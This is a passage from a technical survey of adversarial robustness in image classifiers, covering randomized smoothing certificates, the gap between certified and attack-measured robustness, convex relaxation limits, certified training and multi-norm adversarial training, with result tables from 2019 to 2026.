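Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The theorem still holds with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B.

Suppose σ = 0.25, p_A is at least 0.99 and p_B is at most 0.01. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326, the radius is 0.125 × 4.652, or about 0.58. On a CIFAR-10 image, this noise has a typical ℓ2 length of about 14, which is much larger than the changes it protects against.

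### The worst base classifier

To prove the theorem, Cohen and colleagues looked for the base classifier most vulnerable to attack. With two classes, all we know about f is that it classifies a share p_A of the noisy copies of x correctly. An attack moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ. This makes some points more likely and others less likely, and the ratio of a point's new probability density to its old one depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of δ.

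The correct share therefore drops most if f is right on everything up to some distance in the direction of δ and wrong beyond it. This is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. (The argument is a version of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which identifies the best test for telling two distributions apart.) For this classifier, the correct share after the attack is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

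and no other base classifier with the same p_A does worse. In the example, a change of length 0.4 can lower the correct share from 99% to 77% at most. The share reaches one half at a length of 0.58.

Since the worst case is a real classifier, nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone, but the true radius for a particular network can be much larger. For example, suppose the input is a single number, σ = 1, and f is wrong only on an interval centered on zero that contains 45% of the noisy copies of x = 0. Moving x in either direction puts fewer noisy copies in the interval, so g is right everywhere. The theorem uses only p_A = 0.55 and certifies a radius of 0.13.

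### Sampling, confidence and abstention

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as a guess.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how many receive that class.
3. Compute a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence, using the exact formula for binomial counts.
4. If the bound is above one half, report the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which comes from setting p_B to 1 − p_A. Otherwise abstain.

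If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the bound on p_A is about 0.989 and the radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.57. With only 100 copies and the same 99% agreement, the bound falls to 0.911 and the radius to 0.34.

For any given image, sampling error produces a false certificate at most 0.1% of the time. This hardly affects the totals. If the reported certified accuracy on 10,000 test images is 43%, the true figure is at least 42.8%, again with 99.9% confidence.

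The certificate covers the voting classifier g, not the base network f. An attacker may still fool f on a single image without noise, so a user who wants the guarantee has to take the vote every time. That vote only estimates g's answer, and it uses far fewer noisy copies than certification does. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the prediction procedure abstain when the vote is too close, which keeps the chance of returning a class other than g's below 0.1%. An attacker can make the procedure abstain often by finding a change within the certified radius that leaves the vote nearly tied.

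### What it costs to run

Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet image, using one graphics card. At that rate, certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set would take about 42 hours. They certified only 500 ImageNet images.

Prediction without a certificate is much faster. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds. The procedure was right on 65% of images and abstained on 12%, mostly images that g would have got wrong. With 10,000 copies it abstained on only 1%, but each prediction took 15 seconds.

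### Training the base classifier

A network trained on clean photographs classifies images this noisy badly, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. More noise allows larger certified radii but hides more of the picture. On CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 gave 77% clean accuracy and certified no images at a radius of 1, while σ = 1 gave 47% clean accuracy and certified 22% of images at that radius.

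*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) combined smoothing with adversarial training. Its attack, SmoothAdv, averages the network's probabilities over several noisy copies of the image and uses PGD to increase the loss of that average. An earlier attack averaged the losses instead, which can favor a different change to the image. Suppose there are two classes and two noisy copies. One change gives the correct class probabilities of 0.001 and 0.99 on the two copies, and another gives it 0.4 on both. The first change has the higher average loss (3.5 against 0.9) but fools the network on only one copy. The second fools it on both and has the higher loss when the probabilities are averaged first (0.92 against 0.70).

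They then trained on noisy versions of the attacked images, using up to eight noise samples for each. This raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 from 43% to 58%, and to 63% with pre-training and unlabelled images. Ordinary PGD training of the base network gave noticeably worse certificates. The attack affects only the training of the base classifier, and the theorem holds however that classifier was trained.

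Denoised smoothing avoids training the classifier on noise by removing the noise from each copy before passing it to an ordinary classifier. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) uses a diffusion model as the denoiser. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) credits an earlier paper by Lee with first linking diffusion models to denoised smoothing, and attributes the method's success partly to the availability of large pre-trained classifiers. Unlike diffusion purification, this method provides a certificate. The certificate would still hold with a poor denoiser, but the radii would be smaller.

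### Certified accuracy from 2019 to 2026

The figures below are certified accuracies at ℓ2 radii. For methods that use one noise level for all images, each figure comes from the tested level with the highest certified accuracy at that radius.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.25 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noise (2019) | 43% | 17% | 49% | 19% |
| SmoothAdv (2019) | 58% | 33% | 56% | 28% |
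| Diffusion denoising (2022) | 57.0% | 19.5% | 64.4% | 24.0% |
| Multi-scale denoising (2023) | 39.2% | 16.0% | 55.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual smoothing (2025) | 45.3% | 17.8% | 60.6% | 17.0% |
| HyCAS (2026) | 56.7% | 30.3% | 55.6% | 24.8% |

The three denoising and dual-smoothing rows come from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025). Sun and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image, a tenth as many as Cohen and colleagues, which lowers the largest radii they could certify. Their diffusion-denoising figures are for an off-the-shelf classifier, and fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images can improve those figures significantly.

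Diffusion denoising helps most on ImageNet at small radii, using a classifier with 305 million weights and a denoiser with 552 million. It certified 52.4% of images at a radius of 1. LipNeXt, the large Lipschitz network, certified 22.4% at the same radius, though its proofs involve no sampling. The adversarially trained networks of 2019 still have the best figures in the table on CIFAR-10 and at the larger ImageNet radius.

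Dual smoothing sets the noise level, σ, separately for each image. Sun and colleagues proved that σ may vary from image to image as long as it stays constant within the certified radius. A second smoothed network chooses σ and has its own certificate that the choice will not change within some radius. The final radius is the smaller of the radii certified for the classification and for σ, and the two failure probabilities are added together. Certification took 22.6 seconds per image, compared with 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing on the same graphics card.

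Dual smoothing beat multi-scale denoising, the previous best method with varying noise, at most radii. Its advantage over fixed noise is narrower. On ImageNet, fixed noise of 0.5 did better at every radius Sun and colleagues list up to 1.5, and fixed noise of 1.0 did better at 2.0. On CIFAR-10, dual smoothing beat fixed noise only from a radius of 1.75. Its benefit is that a single system works tolerably at both small and large radii.

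*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes HyCAS, a method that also puts randomness inside the network. HyCAS combines Lipschitz-limited convolutions with random filters and random attention noise, and aims to improve certified ℓ2 robustness and measured ℓ∞ robustness together. The largest gains they report over earlier methods are 7.3% in certified accuracy, on chest X-rays, and 3.1% in accuracy under attack, on skin images.

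There are two reasons to doubt the certificates. First, the proof bounds the stretch from each block of the network at a factor of two, then uses the same bound for any stack of blocks. Such bounds normally multiply, so ten blocks could stretch a distance 1,024 times. Second, at σ = 0.25, HyCAS certifies 8.5% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 2, but the smoothing theorem could support that radius only with about 10¹⁶ noisy copies of an image, all given the same label. Even if the certificates are valid, HyCAS's CIFAR-10 figures are below SmoothAdv's at every radius above zero that both papers list. Dhar and colleagues compare HyCAS with neither SmoothAdv nor diffusion denoising.

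*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula and reports certification nearly ten times as fast. It approximates the network by a linear function near the image and calculates how noise passes through that function. With Laplace noise, it reports 76.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. A gain this large should be treated with caution. The smoothing theorem requires a lower bound on the real network's p_A, and a linear approximation provides one only if there is a proven limit on the approximation's error.

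### Why ℓ∞ budgets are hard

An ℓ2 certificate also covers an ℓ∞ budget of ε if its radius exceeds ε√d, the ℓ2 length of a change of ε in all d input values. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that length is 1.74. At low noise, sampling alone makes this radius impractical to certify. If all n noisy copies get the same label, the 99.9% lower bound on p_A is 0.001^(1/n). With 100,000 copies, this gives a radius of 3.81σ, or 0.95 at σ = 0.25. Reaching 1.74 at this noise level would take about four trillion copies, all with the same label, or nearly 19 years per image at the speed of Cohen and colleagues.

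More noise raises the largest radius that smoothing can certify, but it also makes the noisy copies harder to classify. To certify a radius of 1.74, which is needed to cover 8/255, the base classifier must be right on 99.975% of noisy copies at σ = 0.5. At σ = 1 it needs only 95.9%, but the noise's standard deviation then equals the full brightness range. At a radius of 1.75, Salman and colleagues list 10% certified accuracy for the original method and 24% for their own, SmoothAdv. Networks built for interval bounds or ℓ∞ distances reach 36% to 40% at 8/255. Smoothing is competitive at 2/255, where the required radius is only 0.43. With extra data, SmoothAdv reaches 63% at the slightly larger radius of 0.5, close to the 65% of the best ReLU network at 2/255.

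Switching to another kind of noise does not remove the dependence on d. Let the noise have root-mean-square size σ per value, with any distribution. Choose a pattern s of plus and minus ones, and let the attacker add ε·s to the image. The signed sum of all the values, using the signs in s, then rises by εd. The noise contributes s·η to this sum, with a mean square of dσ² averaged over all patterns, so at least one pattern has a mean square no larger than that. Now take a base classifier that answers correctly whenever the signed sum has risen by less than εd/2. By Chebyshev's inequality, it is wrong on at most a share

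4σ² / (ε²d)

of the noisy copies before the attack, and right on at most that share afterwards.

For σ = 0.25, the share is 8.3% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 0.7% on ImageNet at 4/255. So on ImageNet, even a 99.3% vote may not prove robustness at that radius, whatever the shape of the noise. To keep the share fixed as images grow, σ has to grow in proportion to √d.

This matters less if the extra pixels only show the same scene in more detail. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4-by-4 block of a 224-by-224 image produces a 56-by-56 image with a quarter of the noise, and √d also falls by a factor of four. In practice the required noise is still too large. Covering changes of up to 4/255 in each pixel value of an ImageNet image requires a radius of 6.1, but noise at σ = 1 certifies a radius of only 3.8, even when all 100,000 noisy copies receive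 the same label.

The fewer features an attacker can change, the smaller the ℓ2 radius needed to cover a given ℓ∞ budget. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, smooths language models that classify network traffic, adding noise only to the 14 to 27 features an attacker controls directly. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 then requires a radius of 0.19 to 0.26, compared with 2.8 for a CIFAR-10 image. On two of three datasets, certified accuracy at the required radius was between 55% and 100%. Li was limited to 200 noisy copies per input because each requires a call to a language model, so at σ = 0.25 no certified radius could exceed 0.46.

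## Why proven robustness stays below measured robustness

On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the leading network on RobustBench keeps 73.71% accuracy under the strongest attacks tried on it. SortNet, the network built from ℓ∞ distances, has 40.39% certified accuracy at the same budget. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports 41.78% for a certified network that also trained on generated images. The gap between measured and certified accuracy is 32 to 33 points.

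Comparing measured and proven robustness requires the same norm for both. Dhar and colleagues compare ℓ2 certificates with ℓ∞ attacks when they claim that HyCAS narrows the gap, so the difference between their two figures has no clear meaning.

Even with matching norms, the 33-point gap is between two different networks. Part of the gap could come from proofs that fail on robust networks, and part from certified networks being less robust to begin with. Separating these causes requires trying to both measure and prove robustness on networks of the same architecture.

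### One architecture, two kinds of training

Melis and colleagues trained teacher-student pairs with the same seven-layer architecture. They trained the teacher on PGD examples and the student with AD-CERT, which adds interval bounds to the teacher's guidance.

| Dataset and budget | Teacher: clean | Teacher: AutoAttack | Student: clean | Student: AutoAttack | Student: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
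| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% | 98.97% | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 93.83% | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 33.16% | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

Within its limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier certified none of the ten test images it tried for each teacher. At 8/255 this is weak evidence by itself, because we would expect only about four of the ten to withstand AutoAttack. A verifier that could certify a quarter of all test images would still fail on all ten about 6% of the time. The MNIST results are stronger evidence, because nearly all ten MNIST images should withstand attack.

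For the 8/255 student, measured and proven robustness differ by 0.85 points, or 85 images. For its teacher, they may differ by as much as 42 points. Certified training therefore removes almost all of the uncertainty, but it lowers accuracy by 5.3 points under AutoAttack and by 19.9 points on clean images. The student is less accurate under AutoAttack because it classifies fewer clean images correctly. Of the images it does classify correctly, it withstands AutoAttack on 68%, compared with 57% for the teacher.

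The gap between measured and proven robustness is wider at small budgets. The student has 3.3% of images undecided at 2/255 and 3.0% on Tiny ImageNet, where Melis and colleagues gave the interval bounds much less weight. They also trained CC-DIST, the other method with a teacher, using AD-CERT's settings at 2/255. It scored 69.97% under AutoAttack and 59.80% certified, leaving about 10% of images undecided.

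Elsewhere in the same paper, the 8/255 teacher is a different network, trained for 240 passes through the data instead of 30, with 78.95% clean accuracy and 42.48% under AutoAttack. Melis and colleagues tried four teachers, and the students' certified accuracy stayed between 35.2% and 35.8%. The gap in measured robustness between teacher and student varied more. The best teacher scored 6.0 points above its student under AutoAttack, while the worst, at 35.93%, scored no higher than its student. The worst teacher came from a long run of plain PGD training, so robust overfitting may have weakened it.

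### Where the points go

Results from earlier sections connect the record network to the student. All but the last row are accuracies under attack:

| Network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, with 300 million generated images | 73.71% | |
| WideResNet-28-10, with 500,000 extra photographs | 59.53% | 14.2 |
| WideResNet-28-10, standard images only | 50.96% | 8.6 |
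| Seven-layer teacher, standard images only | 41.99% | 9.0 |
| Seven-layer student | 36.69% | 5.3 |
| Seven-layer student, certified | 35.84% | 0.9 |

About 32 points of the 38-point gap are between networks that were all trained on attacks but differ in size, data and training recipe. Certified training accounts for about 5 points and failed proofs for about 1. This split is rough because different teams trained the networks with different settings. SortNet's design recovers 4.6 of the 38 points.

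Larger networks and more images would not necessarily raise certified accuracy by 32 points. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* tested the effect of data by adding generated images to the training of four certified architectures, and the largest gain was 5.28 points. By comparison, the WideResNet-28-10 in the table gained 8.6 points from half a million extra photographs.

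The gains were largest for networks that were far more accurate on training images than on test images. Adding one million generated images mostly removed that difference, as did adding five or ten million. Once the difference is gone, more images help little, because the network does about as badly on training images as on test images. PGD-trained networks can benefit far more, because they resist attacks on training images much better than attacks on test images.

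The effect of size is harder to judge. Researchers usually compare certified ReLU networks on the same seven-layer architecture. Adding layers can weaken the proofs, because the error in interval bounds grows with depth. Lipschitz networks offer some evidence that size helps in the ℓ2 norm, where LipNeXt improved as it grew. But in the comparison by Hu and colleagues, an older design called AOL certified 49.0% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 108/255 with 136 million weights, while a LipNeXt network almost twice as large certified 43.3%. AOL's higher certified accuracy came with lower clean accuracy, 71.6% against LipNeXt's 85.0%.

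Much of the gap between the best reported measured and proven robustness therefore comes from differences between the networks that adversarial and certified training can produce. Larger networks and more data have made adversarial training more effective, but they have so far helped certified training much less in the ℓ∞ norm.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Proofs fail on PGD-trained networks partly because the bounds are loose. The small network in the earlier example has margin ReLU(z) − ReLU(z) + 0.5, which is always 0.5, but linear bounds gave −0.5 at best. The graph of each unit is a bent line, and the smallest convex shape that contains it is a triangle. At z = 0, the triangles allow the first unit to output 0 and the second to output 1, which gives the same −0.5. Since no convex shape around a single unit can be smaller, a better choice of lines cannot raise the bound.

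Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, proved that this limit applies to a large family of verifiers that relax each layer separately. To measure how far the fast verifiers in that family fall short of the limit, they computed the best possible bound directly, which took a cluster of 1,000 machines and more than 22 years of processor time. They also ran an exact solver for up to an hour per image.

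The results below are for two MNIST networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 units, at a perturbation budget of 0.1. One was trained on PGD examples, and the other was trained to lower a bound from a linear relaxation.

| Test | PGD-trained | Trained for proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 96.67% | 95.91% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 84.14% | 86.61% |
| Accuracy after the exact solver's counterexamples | 83.75% | 85.55% |
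| Certified by the exact solver | 65.63% | 85.55% |
| Certified by the best layer-by-layer relaxation | 38.41% | 82.76% |
| Certified by a fast relaxation | 28.66% | 81.68% |

For the PGD-trained network, the best relaxation certifies ten percentage points more than the fast one but still leaves 45 points undecided. The exact solver certifies another 27 points, so the network was robust on many images where every relaxation of this kind failed to prove it. For the other network, even the fast relaxation comes within four points of the true robustness.

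The network trained for proofs is also more robust. Its true robust accuracy is 85.55%, while the PGD-trained network's cannot exceed 83.75%. The MNIST student of Melis and colleagues was also more accurate than its teacher under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.3. Certified training therefore doesn't always reduce robustness. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) also examines how the performance of certified training depends on the threat model and the data.

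*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier with a tighter relaxation of single units. It reports a fast verifier that beats the strongest possible verifier restricted to the triangles. Branch and bound also gets past the barrier, as it did in the small network.

But splitting soon becomes too slow. The PGD-trained network in the table has only 200 hidden units, yet the exact solver left 18% of images undecided after an hour each. If each split doubles the number of cases and the verifier can discard few of them, ten times the computing time allows only about three more splits. Faster computers alone are therefore unlikely to certify a PGD-trained network with hundreds of millions of weights.

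### What interval bounds cost the network

Certified training avoids this search by making the network simple enough for loose bounds to prove its robustness, which restricts what it can learn. Melis and colleagues measured the effect by removing the interval-bound term from AD-CERT's loss. With the same 8/255 teacher, removing the term raised the student's clean accuracy from 53.49% to 77.08% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 36.46% to 41.64%. At 2/255, where the term had far less weight, it still lowered clean accuracy by 9.4 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 5.2 points.

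Too much weight on the interval bounds can lower even certified accuracy. When Melis and colleagues reduced the weight in steps from 0.05 to 0.0005 on Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack kept rising. Certified accuracy rose at first, because the network classified more images correctly, then fell sharply once the bounds became too loose for the verifier. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* found that certified networks resisted attacks on many images well beyond the required budget, which is another sign of excessive restriction.

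### Why tighter bounds can train worse

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) compared several relaxations and found that none of the tighter ones consistently beat plain intervals, even though tighter bounds overestimate the worst-case loss less and so should restrict the network less during training. The paper attributes this partly to discontinuities in the training loss.

A single ReLU unit can make the bound jump. Let the margin be ReLU(z) + 1, where z ranges from b − 2 to b + 2 and b is trainable. A common rule for linear bounds gives the unit's lower line slope 1 if the range of z extends further above zero than below, and slope 0 otherwise. When b is just below zero, the slope is 0 and the lower bound on the margin is 1, which is the true minimum. When b is just above zero, the slope is 1 and the bound drops to about −1.

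The loss computed from this bound jumps from 0.31 to 1.31, although the network has barely changed. When b is above zero, the gradient also pushes it up, away from the better bound. The interval bound is 1 on both sides of zero, so training with intervals has no such jump.

Melis and colleagues cite a second explanation, from Mao and colleagues. Interval training changes the network so that its interval bounds become tight, but training with other relaxations doesn't have this effect.

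If jumps are the main obstacle, smoothing the loss should help. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) proposes averaging the loss over Gaussian noise in the weights, which turns a jump into a slope. This supports the explanation, but the leading ReLU methods in the 2026 comparison by Melis and colleagues all still train with intervals.

### How much the attacks may overstate

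For the 8/255 student, AutoAttack can overstate robust accuracy by at most 0.85 points. Salman and colleagues' exact solver provides similar checks on plain PGD. For four small MNIST networks trained to be provably robust, the solver gave a definite answer for every image and showed that PGD had overstated robust accuracy by 1.1 to 2.6 points. For a PGD-trained network with one hidden layer, it found errors that PGD had missed on another 2.9% of images, and it left others undecided. AutoAttack is stronger than the PGD attack used there, so it would probably have missed fewer.

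No such check exists for the record network or for the other PGD-trained networks on CIFAR-10. Different attacks agree closely, which suggests the figures are nearly right. But exact solvers finish mainly on networks that are easy to verify, and attacks may also be more accurate on those networks. The drops between the PGD-trained networks in the table could therefore be partly due to attacks working better on some networks than on others.

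If the record for measured robustness were three points too high, the gap would shrink from 33 points to 30. For weak attacks to explain the whole gap, they would have to miss adversarial examples for about 45% of the images that the record network appears to classify robustly. Re-attacks of adversarially trained networks give no evidence of an error that large, though no proof rules one out.

### Does a certificate make a model secure?

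Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates may offer more "security theater" than security. A certificate shows that the prediction stays the same near the input the model receives. If that input is already an adversarial example, the certificate applies to a wrong prediction, and the model's operator can't tell because they don't know the correct label. Their example of a useless classifier that still certifies every input is a smoothed classifier that always gives the same class 75% of the vote.

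Brau and colleagues also distinguish a stable prediction from a correct one, and note that certified accuracy counts only images that the model classifies correctly. The useless classifier would have 10% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The AD-CERT student has 35.84%, so 3,584 of the 10,000 test images keep their correct label whatever an attacker does within the budget. This holds even if the operator can't tell which inputs someone has altered.

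A certificate on an altered input is also more informative than Cullen and colleagues allow. Suppose an attacker can move an image by at most 0.5, and the image that arrives has a certified radius of 0.6. The original image lies within that radius, so the model would have given it the same label. Someone may have altered the image, but the alteration did not change the answer. A successful adversarial example can have a certificate only if its radius is smaller than the distance the attacker moved the image. (For randomised smoothing, this holds with the certificate's stated confidence.)

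This reply depends on knowing the attacker's budget. Cullen and colleagues accept that an attacker who stays within the certified radius cannot change the prediction, but real attackers need not stay within it. The reply also does not cover images that the model misclassifies without any attack, and the student misclassifies 46% of the CIFAR-10 test images. An operator who treats a certificate as evidence that a label is correct would often be misled.

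Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates help attackers by showing where not to search. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) uses this information to attack certified models on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The attack cannot lower certified accuracy, because it can find adversarial examples only outside the certified radius, but it may find ones close to the original input more efficiently. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. That would hinder an attacker who sees only the model's outputs, but a white-box attacker can compute the certificates directly.

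They concede that even a partial guarantee improves security, but argue that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other precautions. They support this mainly by analogy with differential privacy, a method of protecting personal data, where they say companies can use formal guarantees as advertising. They cite no study of how people who rely on robustness certificates behave.

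## Robustness to attacks the benchmark does not contain

RobustBench's main list measures accuracy when an attacker may change each value of a CIFAR-10 image by at most 8/255. Other attackers can make larger changes, alter a few pixels completely or rotate the photograph. A network's score on the list predicts its rank fairly well at larger ℓ∞ budgets and on new photographs, but it poorly predicts accuracy under other kinds of change.

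### Larger budgets and other norms

In Scionis and colleagues' tests, the ranking of CIFAR-10 networks hardly changed at larger ℓ∞ budgets. Croce and colleagues also ran AutoAttack at the usual budget on photographs from other sources, and the networks that were more robust on CIFAR-10 tended to be more robust on those photographs too. But a high rank doesn't guarantee much accuracy at a larger budget, where the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network dropped sharply.

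Results carry over much less well to other norms. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, attacked five published CIFAR-10 networks that other teams had trained for ℓ∞, using 1,000 test images:

| Network | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 50.9% | 59.4% | 5.0% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 56.6% | 63.7% | 8.5% |
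| WideResNet-28-10 (2019) | 59.1% | 65.7% | 8.0% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (2020) | 62.9% | 67.2% | 10.8% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 65.6% | 66.9% | 8.1% |

An ℓ1 budget of 12 lets the attacker change 12 of the 3,072 values by the full brightness range, or more values by smaller amounts. The last network is 14.7 points more robust than the first to ℓ∞ attacks, but only 7.5 points more robust to ℓ2 attacks and 3.1 points to ℓ1 attacks.

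Linear scores suggest a reason. Training against an ℓ∞ attacker shrinks the sum of the absolute weights. But an ℓ1 attacker can lower the score by ε times the largest absolute weight, by changing only the input value with that weight. A classifier with a few large weights can therefore resist the ℓ∞ attacker and still be vulnerable to the ℓ1 attacker.

On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained for ℓ∞ kept 29.8% accuracy at 4/255, 17.7% at an ℓ2 budget of 2, and none at an ℓ1 budget of 255. A small vision transformer kept 41.7%, 45.3% and 2.7%, so the architecture can greatly affect how well ℓ∞ robustness carries over to ℓ2.

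*Auto-ART* (2026) also found that ℓ∞-trained networks are weakest against ℓ1 attacks, but reported smaller drops in accuracy. For ten RobustBench networks, accuracy in the worst norm averaged 23.5 points below accuracy in ℓ∞. In Croce and Hein's table, the drop from ℓ∞ to ℓ1 is between 46 and 58 points. A smaller ℓ1 budget or a weaker ℓ1 attack would produce such a difference, so the smaller drop is weak evidence that the problem has shrunk.

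### Rotations, patches and unforeseen distortions

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, attacked CIFAR-10 networks by rotating images by up to 30 degrees and shifting them by up to 3 pixels. A wide network trained for ℓ∞ at 4/255, half the usual budget, kept 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack but only about 9% under rotations and shifts. An ordinary network kept 5.9% under rotations and shifts, so ℓ∞ training barely helped against these changes. Another network, trained on rotations and shifts, had no accuracy under ℓ∞ attack.

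Croce and Hein tested eight further attacks that none of their networks had met in training. In each, the attacker adjusts the distortion to fool the network, for example by choosing the pattern of the fog. The last column is for a network trained on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes together:

| Attack on a WideResNet-28-10 | Ordinary training | ℓ∞ training | ℓ∞ and ℓ1 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 81.9% | 79.1% |
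| A few pixels | 0.1% | 7.3% | 39.5% |
| Patch | 8.1% | 21.6% | 37.7% |
| Frame around the image | 2.6% | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Fog | 47.3% | 36.0% | 34.8% |
| Snow | 3.9% | 35.9% | 33.4% |
| Striped (Gabor) noise | 35.0% | 52.5% | 50.2% |
| Elastic distortion | 0.2% | 59.4% | 58.6% |
| Changes to JPEG data | 0.0% | 5.1% | 38.7% |
| Worst of the eight | 0.0% | 2.0% | 15.9% |

ℓ∞ training helped against seven of the eight attacks and hurt against fog. But an attacker who could choose among them fooled the network on 98% of images. *ℓ∞ and ℓ1 training* mainly helped against attacks that concentrate their changes on a few values, and against JPEG changes.

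In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. They scored each network on each attack by its accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on that exact attack. The highest average score was 67.76, but no network scored above 3.30 on its worst attack. A classifier that always gave the same class would be right 10% of the time under any attack, so its worst score would be at least 10.

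The minimum over 180 attacks is a severe test because a single attack can decide it. Attacks that move pixels around were generally the hardest to resist. Methods that raise ℓ∞ scores worked less reliably here. Among networks trained on a measure of perceptual similarity, the smaller ResNets usually did better than the larger ones. Adding a million generated images raised the average score but left the worst score about the same.

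Kang, Sun and colleagues (*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, 2019) found that ImageNet defences gave little protection against attacks absent from training. The choice of training attack still affects robustness to other attacks. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) compared 21 attacks and found that training on ℓp changes helped against most semantic attacks, which alter properties such as colour, but training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce ℓp robustness.

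### Training on several norms at once

A trainer can extend the min-max objective by letting the inner attacker choose the norm as well as the change. Croce and Hein compared five ways to do this:

- MAX runs a separate attack in each norm and trains on the example with the highest loss.
- AVG runs the same attacks and trains on all the examples.
- MSD runs one attack, tries a step in each norm at every iteration, and keeps the step that raises the loss most.
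- SAT picks one norm at random for each batch.
- E-AT uses only ℓ∞ and ℓ1, and can pick the norm with the higher recent error rate more often.

They trained a ResNet-18 with each method on CIFAR-10, with the same budgets as before. The times come from shorter runs on the same architecture:

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All three | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 151 |
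| SAT | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% | 161 |
| AVG | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% | 479 |
| MAX | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% | 466 |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% | 306 |
| E-AT | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 160 |

Compared with ℓ∞ training, MAX lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points and ℓ∞ robust accuracy by 2.4 points, and took three times as long. Its ℓ1 robust accuracy was also 11 points lower than that of a network trained only for ℓ1. E-AT came within two points of MAX on all three norms and took about as long as ordinary adversarial training.

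E-AT can skip ℓ2 because of a property of linear classifiers. Suppose one has margin m and weights w, and withstands both an ℓ∞ budget ε∞ and an ℓ1 budget ε₁. The sum of its absolute weights is then below m/ε∞, and its largest absolute weight is below m/ε₁. Since ‖w‖₂² is at most the product of these two quantities, the classifier also withstands every ℓ2 change up to

√(ε∞ · ε₁).

For an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ1 budget of 12, this ℓ2 radius is 0.61, more than the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Deep networks aren't linear, but ℓ2 robustness hardly changed when Croce and Hein varied the two budgets while keeping their product fixed.

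A network already robust in one norm needs little extra training to become more robust in others. After three epochs of E-AT, the WideResNet-70-16 withstood attacks in all three norms on 51.2% of images, up from 8.1%, while its ℓ∞ robust accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3%. One epoch raised the ImageNet transformer's accuracy under attacks in all three norms from 2.7% to 26.7% and lowered its clean accuracy from 72.8% to 68.0%.

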